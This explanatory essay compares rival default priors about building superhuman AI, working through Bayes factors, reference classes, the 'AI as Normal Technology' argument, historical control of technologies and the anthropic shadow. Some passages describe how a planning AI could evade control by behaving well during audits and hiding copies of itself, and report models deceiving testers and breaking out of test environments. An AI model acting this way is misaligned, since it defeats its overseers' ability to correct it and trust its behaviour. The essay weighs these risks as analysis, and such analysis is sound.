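# What to expect by default from building superhuman AI: the rival priors

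## What a default prior is and why the choice matters

Superhuman AI means an AI system, or a group of them, that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and people who follow the subject closely disagree about what would happen if one succeeded. Some expect humanity to die out or lose its influence over the future. Others expect a powerful technology that people go on using and regulating, as they did with electricity. Much of the dispute is about how engineers train AI, what it can do, and whether anyone can correct it. But part of it comes from people's different default priors. A default prior is the probability a person gives an outcome before weighing the specific arguments and evidence about the case.

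Because the two camps start from different defaults, each thinks the other is making the extraordinary claim, though both accept the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The blogger daveshap, in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, applies the maxim to the sentence "AI will probably kill everyone". He finds almost no evidence for it, since AI so far has mostly served productivity and automation, and Claude and ChatGPT, when asked, answer that they care about human life. The forum post *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* argues from five premises: AI keeps improving, intelligence always helps, nobody knows how to align an AI with human values, resources are finite, and nobody can stop an AI that is smarter than the people trying to stop it. It concludes that AI risk is the ordinary claim and "safe" AI the extreme one. A commenter pointed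 out that every rational person thinks their own conclusion follows naturally from the evidence, so by that standard nobody would ever be making an extraordinary claim.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for factual disagreements between optimists and pessimists about AI and found few. They used a set of language models to extract chains of premises from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared the optimistic chains with the pessimistic ones. On existential risk (the risk that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects), opposing speakers mostly disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what.

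One of their pairs is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety. The two agree on the current state of the technology, and both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun reasons from the history of technology, in which countermeasures have followed every breakthrough. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. The analysis adds the unstated premise that nobody has ever done this. So each man can point to a record that the other's forecast departs from. The analysis covers only one podcast's guests, and the reasons they gave may not be why they hold their beliefs. Still, the disagreement is roughly what one would expect if people started from different defaults.

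### Four outcomes that the debate runs together

A probability is not much use until it is clear what it is a probability of. Extinction is the death of all humans. Disempowerment leaves humans alive but permanently unable to decide their own future. Under continued human control, people go on directing AI systems and can still correct them or switch them off. There is also a fourth possibility, which tends to drop out of the argument: a good future in which humans no longer control events, where AI systems settle the large questions while people live well and run their own affairs. (If people live well but can never again change anything that matters to them, that is still disempowerment, however pleasant.)

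Surveys often combine extinction and disempowerment in one question. One of the largest polls of AI researchers asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible and disempowerment fairly likely could give the same number as someone who thinks the reverse.

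Other studies draw the line more narrowly. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked sceptical and concerned forecasters about "existential catastrophe". Jhrosenberg gives the definition in forum comments, and one clause requires a human population below 1 million for at least a million years. Billions of comfortable but powerless people would not meet that clause. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, but its median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%. The typical concerned forecaster apparently expected AI to displace humans in this way, but thought they would probably avoid catastrophe as the study defined it.

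### Odds, Bayes factors and the size of the gap

Priors are easiest to compare as odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 50% is 1 to 1, or even odds. The Bayes factor of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Updating on the evidence then takes one multiplication:

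new odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Take two people considering the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. One starts at 0.12% and the other at 20%, the median forecasts of the two groups that Rosenberg and colleagues brought together. (Those were considered forecasts at the end of a long argument, so they are not priors in the strict sense. They do give a realistic idea of how far apart informed people stand.)

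The first person starts at odds of 0.0012 / 0.9988, or about 1 to 832, and needs evidence with a Bayes factor of about 832 to reach even odds. The second person starts at 1 to 4 and needs a factor of 4. Their starting odds differ by a factor of about 208.

Suppose a testing laboratory catches an AI system secretly copying itself to avoid a shutdown. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that such a finding has a 60% chance of turning up in a world headed for catastrophe and a 15% chance in a world that is not. Its Bayes factor is 60 / 15 = 4. The person who started at 20% is now at 50%, and the person who started at 0.12% is now at 0.48%. Both have updated correctly, but their odds still differ by a factor of 208, because multiplying both odds by 4 leaves their ratio unchanged.

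Evidence with a Bayes factor of 832 could have at most a 0.12% chance of appearing if no catastrophe were coming, even if it were certain to appear before one. Single warning signs are rarely that reliable. Weaker evidence can add up, though. For example, five independent findings with a factor of 4 each multiply to 1,024, which would move the sceptic past even odds. But five worrying results from similar models, trained in similar ways by a handful of companies, might be so closely related that they count for little more than one.

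Percentages understate how much evidence separates very low probabilities. A commenter in the discussion *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities* pointed out that moving from 0.01% to 1% takes more evidence than moving from 10% to 90%, though the second change looks much larger. The Bayes factors are about 101 and 81, respectively.

### What "extraordinary" means

A claim is extraordinary if it is improbable under the chosen default, so changing the default changes which claim needs strong evidence. A commenter on the post *i believe some ai doomers are overconfident* wrote that whoever chooses the baseline "is the sovereign".

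However, fully reversing the sceptic's argument takes a default of around 99% catastrophe. The claim that things will go well then has prior odds of 1 to 99 and needs a Bayes factor of 99 to reach even odds. Someone who starts at 20% gives the absence of catastrophe 80%, so neither claim is extraordinary to them, and moderate evidence could settle the matter either way.

*Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (Deming, 2016) traces the maxim's history and reports that it came without a neutral standard for what counts as extraordinary. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the wording in 1979 but never defined "extraordinary". Two centuries ago, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace did define it, using an urn that holds a million balls, all white except for one black ball. Drawing the black ball is extraordinary because it belongs to such a small class. That definition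 works for urns, where someone has counted the balls. Marcello Truzzi, who demanded "extraordinary proof" in a letter on parapsychology, defined the extraordinary as the unexpected, and conceded that how much an event surprises us depends on our own experience and background. For example, the existence of ice would be an extraordinary claim to someone who had always lived in the tropics and heard nothing of other climates.

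Deming prefers a stricter sense of "extraordinary", which he finds in the philosopher David Hume. A claim is extraordinary only if a massive body of existing evidence directly contradicts it, and being new or unpopular is not enough. In this sense, the maxim doesn't help either camp much, because nobody has a mass of observations of superhuman AI behaving well or badly. A sceptic can answer that the relevant observations come from centuries of other technologies, and that they directly contradict the prediction of doom. Whether that answer works depends on which past technologies count as the same kind of thing as superhuman AI.

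### The reference class problem

A reference class is the set of past cases to which someone assigns a new case, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of car insurance. To estimate a driver's risk of an accident, an insurer might look at past accidents among drivers in the same city, then narrow the class by age or type of car.

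But every driver belongs to many classes (drivers in the city, drivers of that age, owners of that model), and the accident rate differs between them. This is the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem remains even if we don't define probability as a frequency in a set of cases, because other accounts of probability have their own versions of it. Part of his remedy is to treat every probability as conditional. The probability of an accident given that the driver is 19 can then differ from the probability given that she drives a van, without any conflict. This clarifies what the probabilities mean but doesn't settle which one to act on.

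According to the same essay, the choice of past data might change car insurance estimates by something like 20%, which insurers can tolerate. The problem is worse for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, whom the essay quotes, observes that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. The problem is worse still for superhuman AI. The base rate of human extinction is zero if we class it as a new technology, but if we class it as the arrival of a more capable species, the less capable party has often fared badly.

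The essay considers several possible reference classes, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, and rejects them all. It argues that none of them bears on whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and that extinction from AI has no reference class, although it grants that this is a matter of degree. This is a good reason to distrust any precise figure, but people still need a default. A government that permits or forbids a technology acts as if some range of probabilities were right, even if no official writes it down. The essay suggests that forecasts of AI risk probably depend strongly on people's priors.

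There is also no obvious neutral way to make the choice. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once. But they cannot solve it for an individual case, such as superhuman AI. Asking language models doesn't help much either. Kauk put the researchers' survey question to 241 of them and got a median answer of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks this agreement probably reflects the models' training data, including published polls of experts.

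### The five defaults

Five starting points do most of the work in the debate.

- The technology default is the expectation that humans will keep control of AI as they have of most technologies, and it makes extinction and disempowerment surprising.
- On the displacement default, a more capable species or society displaces a less capable one, so the surprise would be continued human control over something that outthinks us.
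- The random-goals default holds that an AI whose goals nobody successfully chose will have goals that conflict with human survival or control, which makes any good outcome surprising unless someone first solves the problem of choosing the goals.
- According to the human-data default, systems trained on human text and judgments will take on human dispositions, and extinction at the hands of an AI with no regard for people would be the surprise (disempowerment less so, given how some humans behave with power).
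- The benevolence default is the expectation that greater intelligence brings better values or kinder conduct, so that extinction would be surprising and a good future without human control would not.

These defaults rest on different kinds of argument. The technology and displacement defaults rely on counts of past cases, so they face the reference class problem. The random-goals default rests more on reasoning about how people make AI systems. Its best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical reply to them, summarises their thesis as the claim that present training methods will produce alien entities whose preferences differ greatly from ours, and that these entities will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

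Some of these defaults are compatible. Someone could believe both that the more capable party takes over and that greater intelligence makes it kinder, and would then expect a good future in which humans no longer control events. Someone who holds the technology default would call that forecast extraordinary too, even though it doesn't involve extinction.

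## The case that humans keep control of their technologies

The fullest defence of the technology default is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025 with Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They present this as the median outcome but give no probability for it.

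Narayanan and Kapoor start from a default prior, though they don't call it that. They assume that AI resembles past technologies closely enough for well-established patterns to apply, unless specific evidence shows otherwise. This is consistent with their essay rejecting every reference class for extinction from AI, because they use history to predict how organisations take up and regulate new tools, not to estimate the chance of survival.

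### Slow steps from method to use

The essay separates several stages that people often lump together as "AI progress". Invention produces a new method. Innovation turns the method into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and over a longer period they change their habits, organisations and laws to suit them. Narayanan's slides on the same argument, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage: language models, an AI code editor, individuals making simple apps with AI, and "extreme personalization". Different limits apply to how fast each stage can go, and a laboratory breakthrough directly speeds up only invention.

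Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric motors did little for measured productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant training and managing workers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of the same lag in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

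The lag is longer where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods can fail in ways that testers miss. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This made the tool look accurate on old records but didn't help warn doctors who hadn't yet noticed anything.

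This matters for control because, on their account, AI's benefits and harms mostly arise when people deploy it rather than when they develop it. If deployment takes decades, people have that long to find and fix faults.

Scott Alexander disputes the premise in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon reach superintelligence. He thinks that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that hospitals buying sepsis software are among the most cautious. Doctors have adopted AI without waiting for their hospitals, and he cites a study in which 76% of them used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion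 on a diagnosis. The two sides' figures are far apart even on current use, though both could be right because the questions differed.

Alexander's better point is that AI companies can adopt new models quickly. They are lightly regulated, know more about AI than anyone, and can use a new model in their own research as soon as it exists. If a dangerous system first gets out of hand inside the company that built it, slow adoption by hospitals and factories won't protect anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar limit for misuse, writing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. So slow diffusion is a good reason to expect gradual economic change, but a much weaker reason to expect continued control. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves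 say that the economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that a reader could accept one without the other.

### Power rather than intelligence

Their argument about safety begins by distinguishing intelligence from power. They say intelligence has no agreed definition that would let anyone rank species on a single scale. Control depends on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools have given them the power to change the planet's climate.

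This is why Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a separate species. That picture puts mice, chimpanzees, humans and AI on a ladder of intelligence, and suggests that a more intelligent AI will treat us as we treat chimpanzees. If human power comes from tools, better AI also makes humans more powerful. The relevant comparison is then between an AI system and people who have their own AI systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent.

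Alexander answers with a joke borrowed from a 2017 paper on "super-sized machines". Size, like intelligence, has no single definition (is a long, thin snake bigger than a person?), but a jumbo jet is still larger than a human. This is a fair reply to the claim that superintelligence makes no sense, but it doesn't settle who would hold power, because people can control machines larger than themselves, as pilots do with jumbo jets.

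Chess fits the comparison less well. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a human who teams up with a chess program can now hardly do better than defer to it. They expect few important real-world tasks to become like this, and they predict that forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests will not. But language models have been closing in on the best human forecasters, and they have out-persuaded human opponents in controlled debates, although changing someone's opinion is easier than getting them to harm themselves. If most cognitive work did become like chess, as the definition of superhuman AI implies, "people acting with the help of AI" might just mean people approving whatever the AI had decided.

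Narayanan and Kapoor describe the route to disaster in two steps. Growing capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to loss of control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. People who worry about superintelligence tend to treat the first step as inevitable, so they concentrate on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step by making sure that capable systems never get enough power to cause a catastrophe.

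### The means of control

The proposed methods for keeping control of AI are mostly ones that engineers and regulators already use. An audit checks how well a system does its job, before deployment and periodically afterwards. Monitoring alerts a person when the system departs from its expected behaviour. A fail-safe puts the system into a safe state when something breaks, and a circuit breaker stops it when it crosses a set limit. Under "least privilege", each program gets access only to what its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible, or have a simpler and more reliable AI system check a more capable one.

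None of this requires a person to approve every action or the AI to have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think that requiring approval for every action would either lead to rubber-stamping or make products lose out to cheaper, less safe ones. They write in their newsletter that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

Liability and licensing give companies a reason to use these methods. The essay's best example is self-driving cars. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had worse safety results. Regulators revoked Cruise's licence, it fell behind, and its owner decided to close the business. Waymo, which had the more cautious reputation, became the leader.

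Narayanan and Kapoor think that this kind of selection would also catch an AI system with badly specified goals. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it responsibility for a factory. Selection could miss a system that behaves well during testing and badly once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI systems to look for deception, and protect the things it might attack.

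This shows that means of control exist, but not that companies have them ready. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes exercises in April and June 2025 that simulated a loss of control at a leading AI company. The paper reports that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. More money and practice might close that gap, as the default's defenders would expect. But a default that relies on existing safeguards has to be judged by their current state, and some of them barely exist yet.

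### What control has meant in practice

Much of the default's appeal comes from history. People have built many dangerous things, and they have usually managed to correct the worst faults.

Aviation is perhaps the clearest example of a society keeping control of a technology even when the people operating it lose control. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people. In both cases, flight software responded to a false reading from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down, and the pilots couldn't overcome it. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash, after letting it fly for more than four months following the first. Boeing changed the software so that it compared two sensors and could no longer override the pilots in the same way, and the American regulator cleared the plane to fly again after 20 months.

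Biologists working on recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another, took precautions before any harm was known. In 1974, a group led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February to work out safety rules, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. It relaxed them over the following years, when the feared accidents did not happen. This is the closest precedent to what people worried about AI ask for. However, the field was small and depended heavily on public grants, and the pause was short, so we can't infer from it whether scientists would have held back for decades from something both dangerous and extremely profitable.

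Control came more slowly with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, in 1987, 13 years after the first warning. Rich countries had ended almost all production by 1996. Scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover in the 2060s, about 90 years after the warning. It helped that only a few companies made CFCs and that they could develop substitutes.

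Nuclear weapons are the weakest example of humans keeping control of a technology. The two dropped on Japan in 1945 killed well over 100,000 people, and nobody has used one in war since. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop more countries from acquiring them, came into force 25 years after the bombings. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to roughly 12,000. But nine countries have them, and none can make the others give theirs up.

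Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from harm, rather than restricting who can have AI. They don't offer nuclear policy as a model. Enforcing that policy has taken inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it has worked as well as it has because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that determined rivals can match the leading systems within months. They also leave military AI out of their analysis. Resilience may be sensible policy, but it gives up the form of control that contained nuclear weapons, the most dangerous technology on this list.

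In most of these cases, people corrected the technology only after it had done serious harm, and correcting it took months or decades. Trial and error works as long as no single error is too large, and it worked here because the early failures left nearly everyone alive and still in charge.

### When control slipped

Living things have been harder to correct. In 1935, Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, poisoned native predators that tried to eat them, and spread across northern Australia. Nobody has found a way to get rid of them. People have partly regained control of Australia's rabbits, which bred into the hundreds of millions after a landowner released some in 1859. In 1950, government scientists introduced a virus that killed most of the rabbits, but the survivors grew resistant.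 The authorities were testing a second virus on an island in 1995 when it escaped to the mainland before its planned release.

Health officials contained a laboratory escape of smallpox in 1978, but not an influenza strain that appeared in 1977 and may also have escaped from a laboratory. The smallpox infected Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked in the same building as a virus laboratory in Birmingham, England. She died. Officials isolated and vaccinated hundreds of people, and only her mother caught the disease from her. In the following years, the world's laboratories destroyed or handed over their samples until only two official stores remained. The influenza strain spread around the world and circulated until 2009. It was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, so many scientists suspect that it came from a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Smallpox was easier to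 contain because it causes obvious symptoms and officials already had a good vaccine, whereas influenza spreads too quickly for anyone to trace every contact.

People have sometimes only narrowly kept control of nuclear weapons. In 1961, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a government engineer later concluded that one simple switch had prevented a detonation. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. These incidents count as successes for the technology default because the safeguards held, but safeguards that depend on a single switch or one officer's judgment offer little reassurance about the next time.

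Software is the nearest precedent for AI. On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program meant to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread much too aggressively. Within hours it had reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network, and slowed many until they were useless. Morris considered releasing a second worm to stop the first, then realised he had lost control of it.

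The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) describes how other people stopped the worm. Researchers and system administrators in California identified it and warned their colleagues, and someone at MIT told others to disconnect from the network. Teams at MIT and Berkeley spent the night taking the worm apart. Most of the people involved were strangers to one another and no one was in charge, but they regained control quickly. Five weeks later, a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University was officially announced, with four part-time staff. Building a wider network of such teams to prepare for future worms took more than 15 years, mainly because the teams had to learn to trust each other.

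Later worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that attackers briefly had the advantage over defenders. Society responded with better software updates, automated testing and rewards for reporting flaws, while keeping computers and the internet open to everyone. They present this as a success for resilience, and it was, but the worms could not analyse the new defences or adapt to them.

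Safeguards can also act faster than people. In May 2010, automated trading contributed to the "Flash Crash", in which American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall, and regulators later added circuit breakers for individual shares.

Across these cases, whether people kept control of a technology seems to depend more on whether it could reproduce than on how destructive it was. Hydrogen bombs stay where people put them, but toads and influenza viruses reproduced, and nobody could undo their release. People still contained the Morris worm and the Birmingham smallpox outbreak, because they could respond faster than these spread.

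### Technologies that plan

Critics of the default object that a capable AI system could do more than copy itself. Unlike aircraft or influenza, it could also make plans and model the people who operate it. Each correction described above depended on engineers or officials studying a failure that couldn't anticipate their response. A system that understood its overseers might behave well during audits, hide copies before anyone looked for them, and avoid the small failures that would have warned people about a large one. The objection is no longer purely hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' servers, according to the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026).

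Defenders reply that humans still choose how much autonomy to grant AI systems. An AI system that can plan still can't run a power grid unless someone connects it to one. In the newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, in its permissions and the institutions around it. An AI can't remove those limits by improving its own design. Their opponents partly agree. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, both sides agree that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

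But thousands of companies and governments make this choice separately, and each has reasons to grant AI a little more autonomy than its rivals do. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They add that earlier races to cut corners on safety, in steamboats, meatpacking and early aviation, ended once regulators made companies pay for the harm they caused. But they also acknowledge that this hasn't worked well for social media. It is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm, so the companies have faced few consequences and regulators have been slow to act. If an AI system concealed its failures, the harm it caused would be similarly hard to prove.

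Human choice also limits AI less if the AI can influence the humans. Alexander expects AI companies with superintelligent systems to use them to get past other obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Whether he is right depends partly on how persuasive AI becomes, and persuasion is one of the two abilities that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted would stay near the human level.

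The joint statement defines "strong AGI" as systems that can do virtually everything humans can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Its authors all accept that if someone develops and deploys such a system within the next decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor think the view could survive if strong AGI arrived more gradually, but they consider that outcome too far off to foresee or plan for. They also say that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. The *AI 2027* authors expect controls other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Applying the technology default to superhuman AI therefore extends it to a case that its most careful defenders decline to cover. That extension might still be right, but it has to be argued for separately.

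People who extend the technology default to superhuman AI see loss of control as the extraordinary claim. It requires an AI system to gain power that nobody meant to give it, or that people gave it and later regretted, and then to keep that power while developers, regulators and rival AI systems all try to take it back. No machine has ever done this. Temporary or local losses of control are fairly common. Robert Morris lost control of his worm within hours of releasing it, and the cane toads introduced to Queensland are still there. Under the technology default, the surprising outcome would be for humans to lose control of AI everywhere and never recover it.

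## What a record without extinction can show

No invention has killed everyone. This is the simplest evidence for the technology default, and unlike the histories of aircraft or CFCs, it leads directly to a probability. The calculation is short, but the answer depends heavily on what we believe before looking at the record and which inventions we count, and the record can't settle either choice.

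### From a clean record to a probability

Suppose that every threatening invention has the same unknown chance p of causing extinction, independently of the others. The chance that n of them in a row turn out harmless is then (1 − p)^n. Getting from this to an estimate of p takes a prior, which here means a spread of belief over all the values p might have. Statisticians often use a Beta distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. They work rather like imaginary earlier cases: a cases of extinction and b harmless ones. The weight on each value of p is proportional to

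p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

To update on the record, we multiply this by (1 − p)^n, which simply adds n to the second exponent. The result is another Beta distribution, with b + n in place of b, and its average is

expected p = a / (a + b + n)

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every value of p as equally likely and gives 1/(n + 2). This is Laplace's "rule of succession", which he applied to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Another common choice, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and gives 0.5/(n + 1). The table adds a third prior for someone who starts out thinking that about 1 in 100 threatening inventions would cause extinction.

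| Prior | Before any record | After 7 harmless inventions | After 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.93% | 0.56% |

The first two priors both start from a 50% chance that a threatening invention kills everyone, which few people would accept if asked directly. After seven inventions without an extinction, their estimates differ by a factor of nearly two, and they still do after 80. The third prior's estimate hardly changes after seven, because that prior already contains the equivalent of 99 harmless cases.

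### Which inventions count

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, applied the Beta(0.5, 0.5) formula to the history of technology. He picked out inventions from a historical timeline for which he could construct a story about how they might risk a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. Counting each one separately gave an expected extinction rate of 0.61%, and grouping them into distinct categories gave 5%. For a third count, he used the share of today's emerging technologies that come with plausible claims of extinction risk to estimate how many past inventions he would have found threatening. This gave 6.33%. The formula implies that his three counts were about 81, 9 and 7.

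He also calculated which extinction rates would make a clean record very unlikely. If the true rate is r, then n inventions all turn out harmless with probability (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 1% and solving for r gives

r = 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

At the 1% level, he could exclude rates above 5.53% with the largest count of threatening inventions, but only rates above 48.7% with the smallest count, which was seven. If each invention had a 45% chance of killing everyone, there would still be about a 1.5% chance that none of the seven did, so his test would not rule out that rate.

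Freitas-Groff admits that his definition of "threatening" is subjective and that the results depend heavily on the prior. He thinks the expected rates are probably too high because they start from 50% and ignore other information, such as humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years. He suggests treating them as something like an upper bound, which is reasonable only if superhuman AI is no more dangerous than the typical invention on the list. In the comments on the forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, he wrote that his own final estimates were higher than the priors he had calculated.

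The count could also fall well outside his range. Someone who included 10,000 inventions of every kind would get a rate of 0.005%, but most of them would be things like umbrellas, which nobody had reason to fear. Someone who thinks only inventions that make their own plans are relevant might say that n is zero, which would give 50%, the same as the prior.

Even the label "harmless" is provisional, because the 0.61% to 6.33% range covers only extinction within 50 years of an invention. Nuclear weapons reached 50 years in 1995 without causing extinction, but they still exist and could cause a catastrophe.

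### Why survivors always find a clean record

No invention has caused human extinction, but if one had, nobody would be left to observe it. The bias that arises because only survivors can look back at the record is called observer selection. If survivors would see a clean record whether inventions were safe or deadly, that record might be much weaker evidence than the Beta calculation assumes.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) made this argument in *Anthropic Shadow* about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions. "Anthropic shadow" is their name for the range of possible disasters that we can't see in our past because we wouldn't be here if they had happened.

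Their main example is an eruption on the scale of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Suppose that such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and that humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Now imagine 1,000 planets like ours. The eruption happens on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. Together with the 500 planets that had no eruption, this leaves 550 planets with people, of which 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took this frequency as the risk would estimate it at about 9% when it is really 50%, an underestimate by a factor of 5.5.

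In general, if P is the chance of the disaster and Q is the chance of surviving it, the share of survivors with a disaster in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

As Q approaches zero, the underestimate grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

Observer selection doesn't always hide disasters. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), an earlier paper by Ćirković, discusses the asteroid impact at the end of the age of dinosaurs. Only impacts within a narrow range would have caused the kind of mass extinction that eventually led to humans. If we needed such an impact to exist, we would find one in our past even if such impacts were very rare.

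These papers are mainly about natural hazards, but the argument seems to apply to technology too. An invention that is certain to kill everyone if it goes wrong has a Q of zero. If survival then provides no evidence, the clean record leaves the estimate at its prior value, which is 50% for the first two priors in the table. That would remove one of the main supports for the technology default.

### The reply that survival is evidence

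In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the argument. In the example with 1,000 planets, we already knew that the chance of an eruption was 50%, but real survivors have to work it out. Thomas points out that their long survival is itself evidence that the chance is low.

Suppose people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. They know that humans survive one eruption in ten, and they use Bayes factors to compare the hypothesis that the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 with the hypothesis that it is 1/11.

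- If the chance is 1/2, life had only about a 0.14% chance of lasting through all 11 periods. If it is 1/11, life had a 39% chance. Survival therefore favours the safer hypothesis by a factor of about 280.
- Among histories in which life survives, exactly one eruption occurs 39% of the time if the chance is 1/2, and 10% of the time if it is 1/11. The count of eruptions therefore favours the more dangerous hypothesis by a factor of about 3.9.

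Dividing 280 by 3.9 leaves a factor of about 72 in favour of 1/11, which is also the observed frequency. A coin that landed heads once in 11 flips would give the same factor. According to Thomas, people who argue for the anthropic shadow focus on the second step and neglect the first. When both steps are taken into account, the observed frequency is a good guide to the risk, provided the record is long enough.

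Much of the appeal of the anthropic shadow comes from comparisons with biased samples. If a woman fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only large fish, she learns almost nothing about how many small fish are in the pond. Thomas agrees, but changes the story so that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The size of the holes is then good evidence that there are no small fish, even though the net couldn't have caught any. Her evidence favors whichever hypothesis made it more likely, whether or not she could have caught a small fish.

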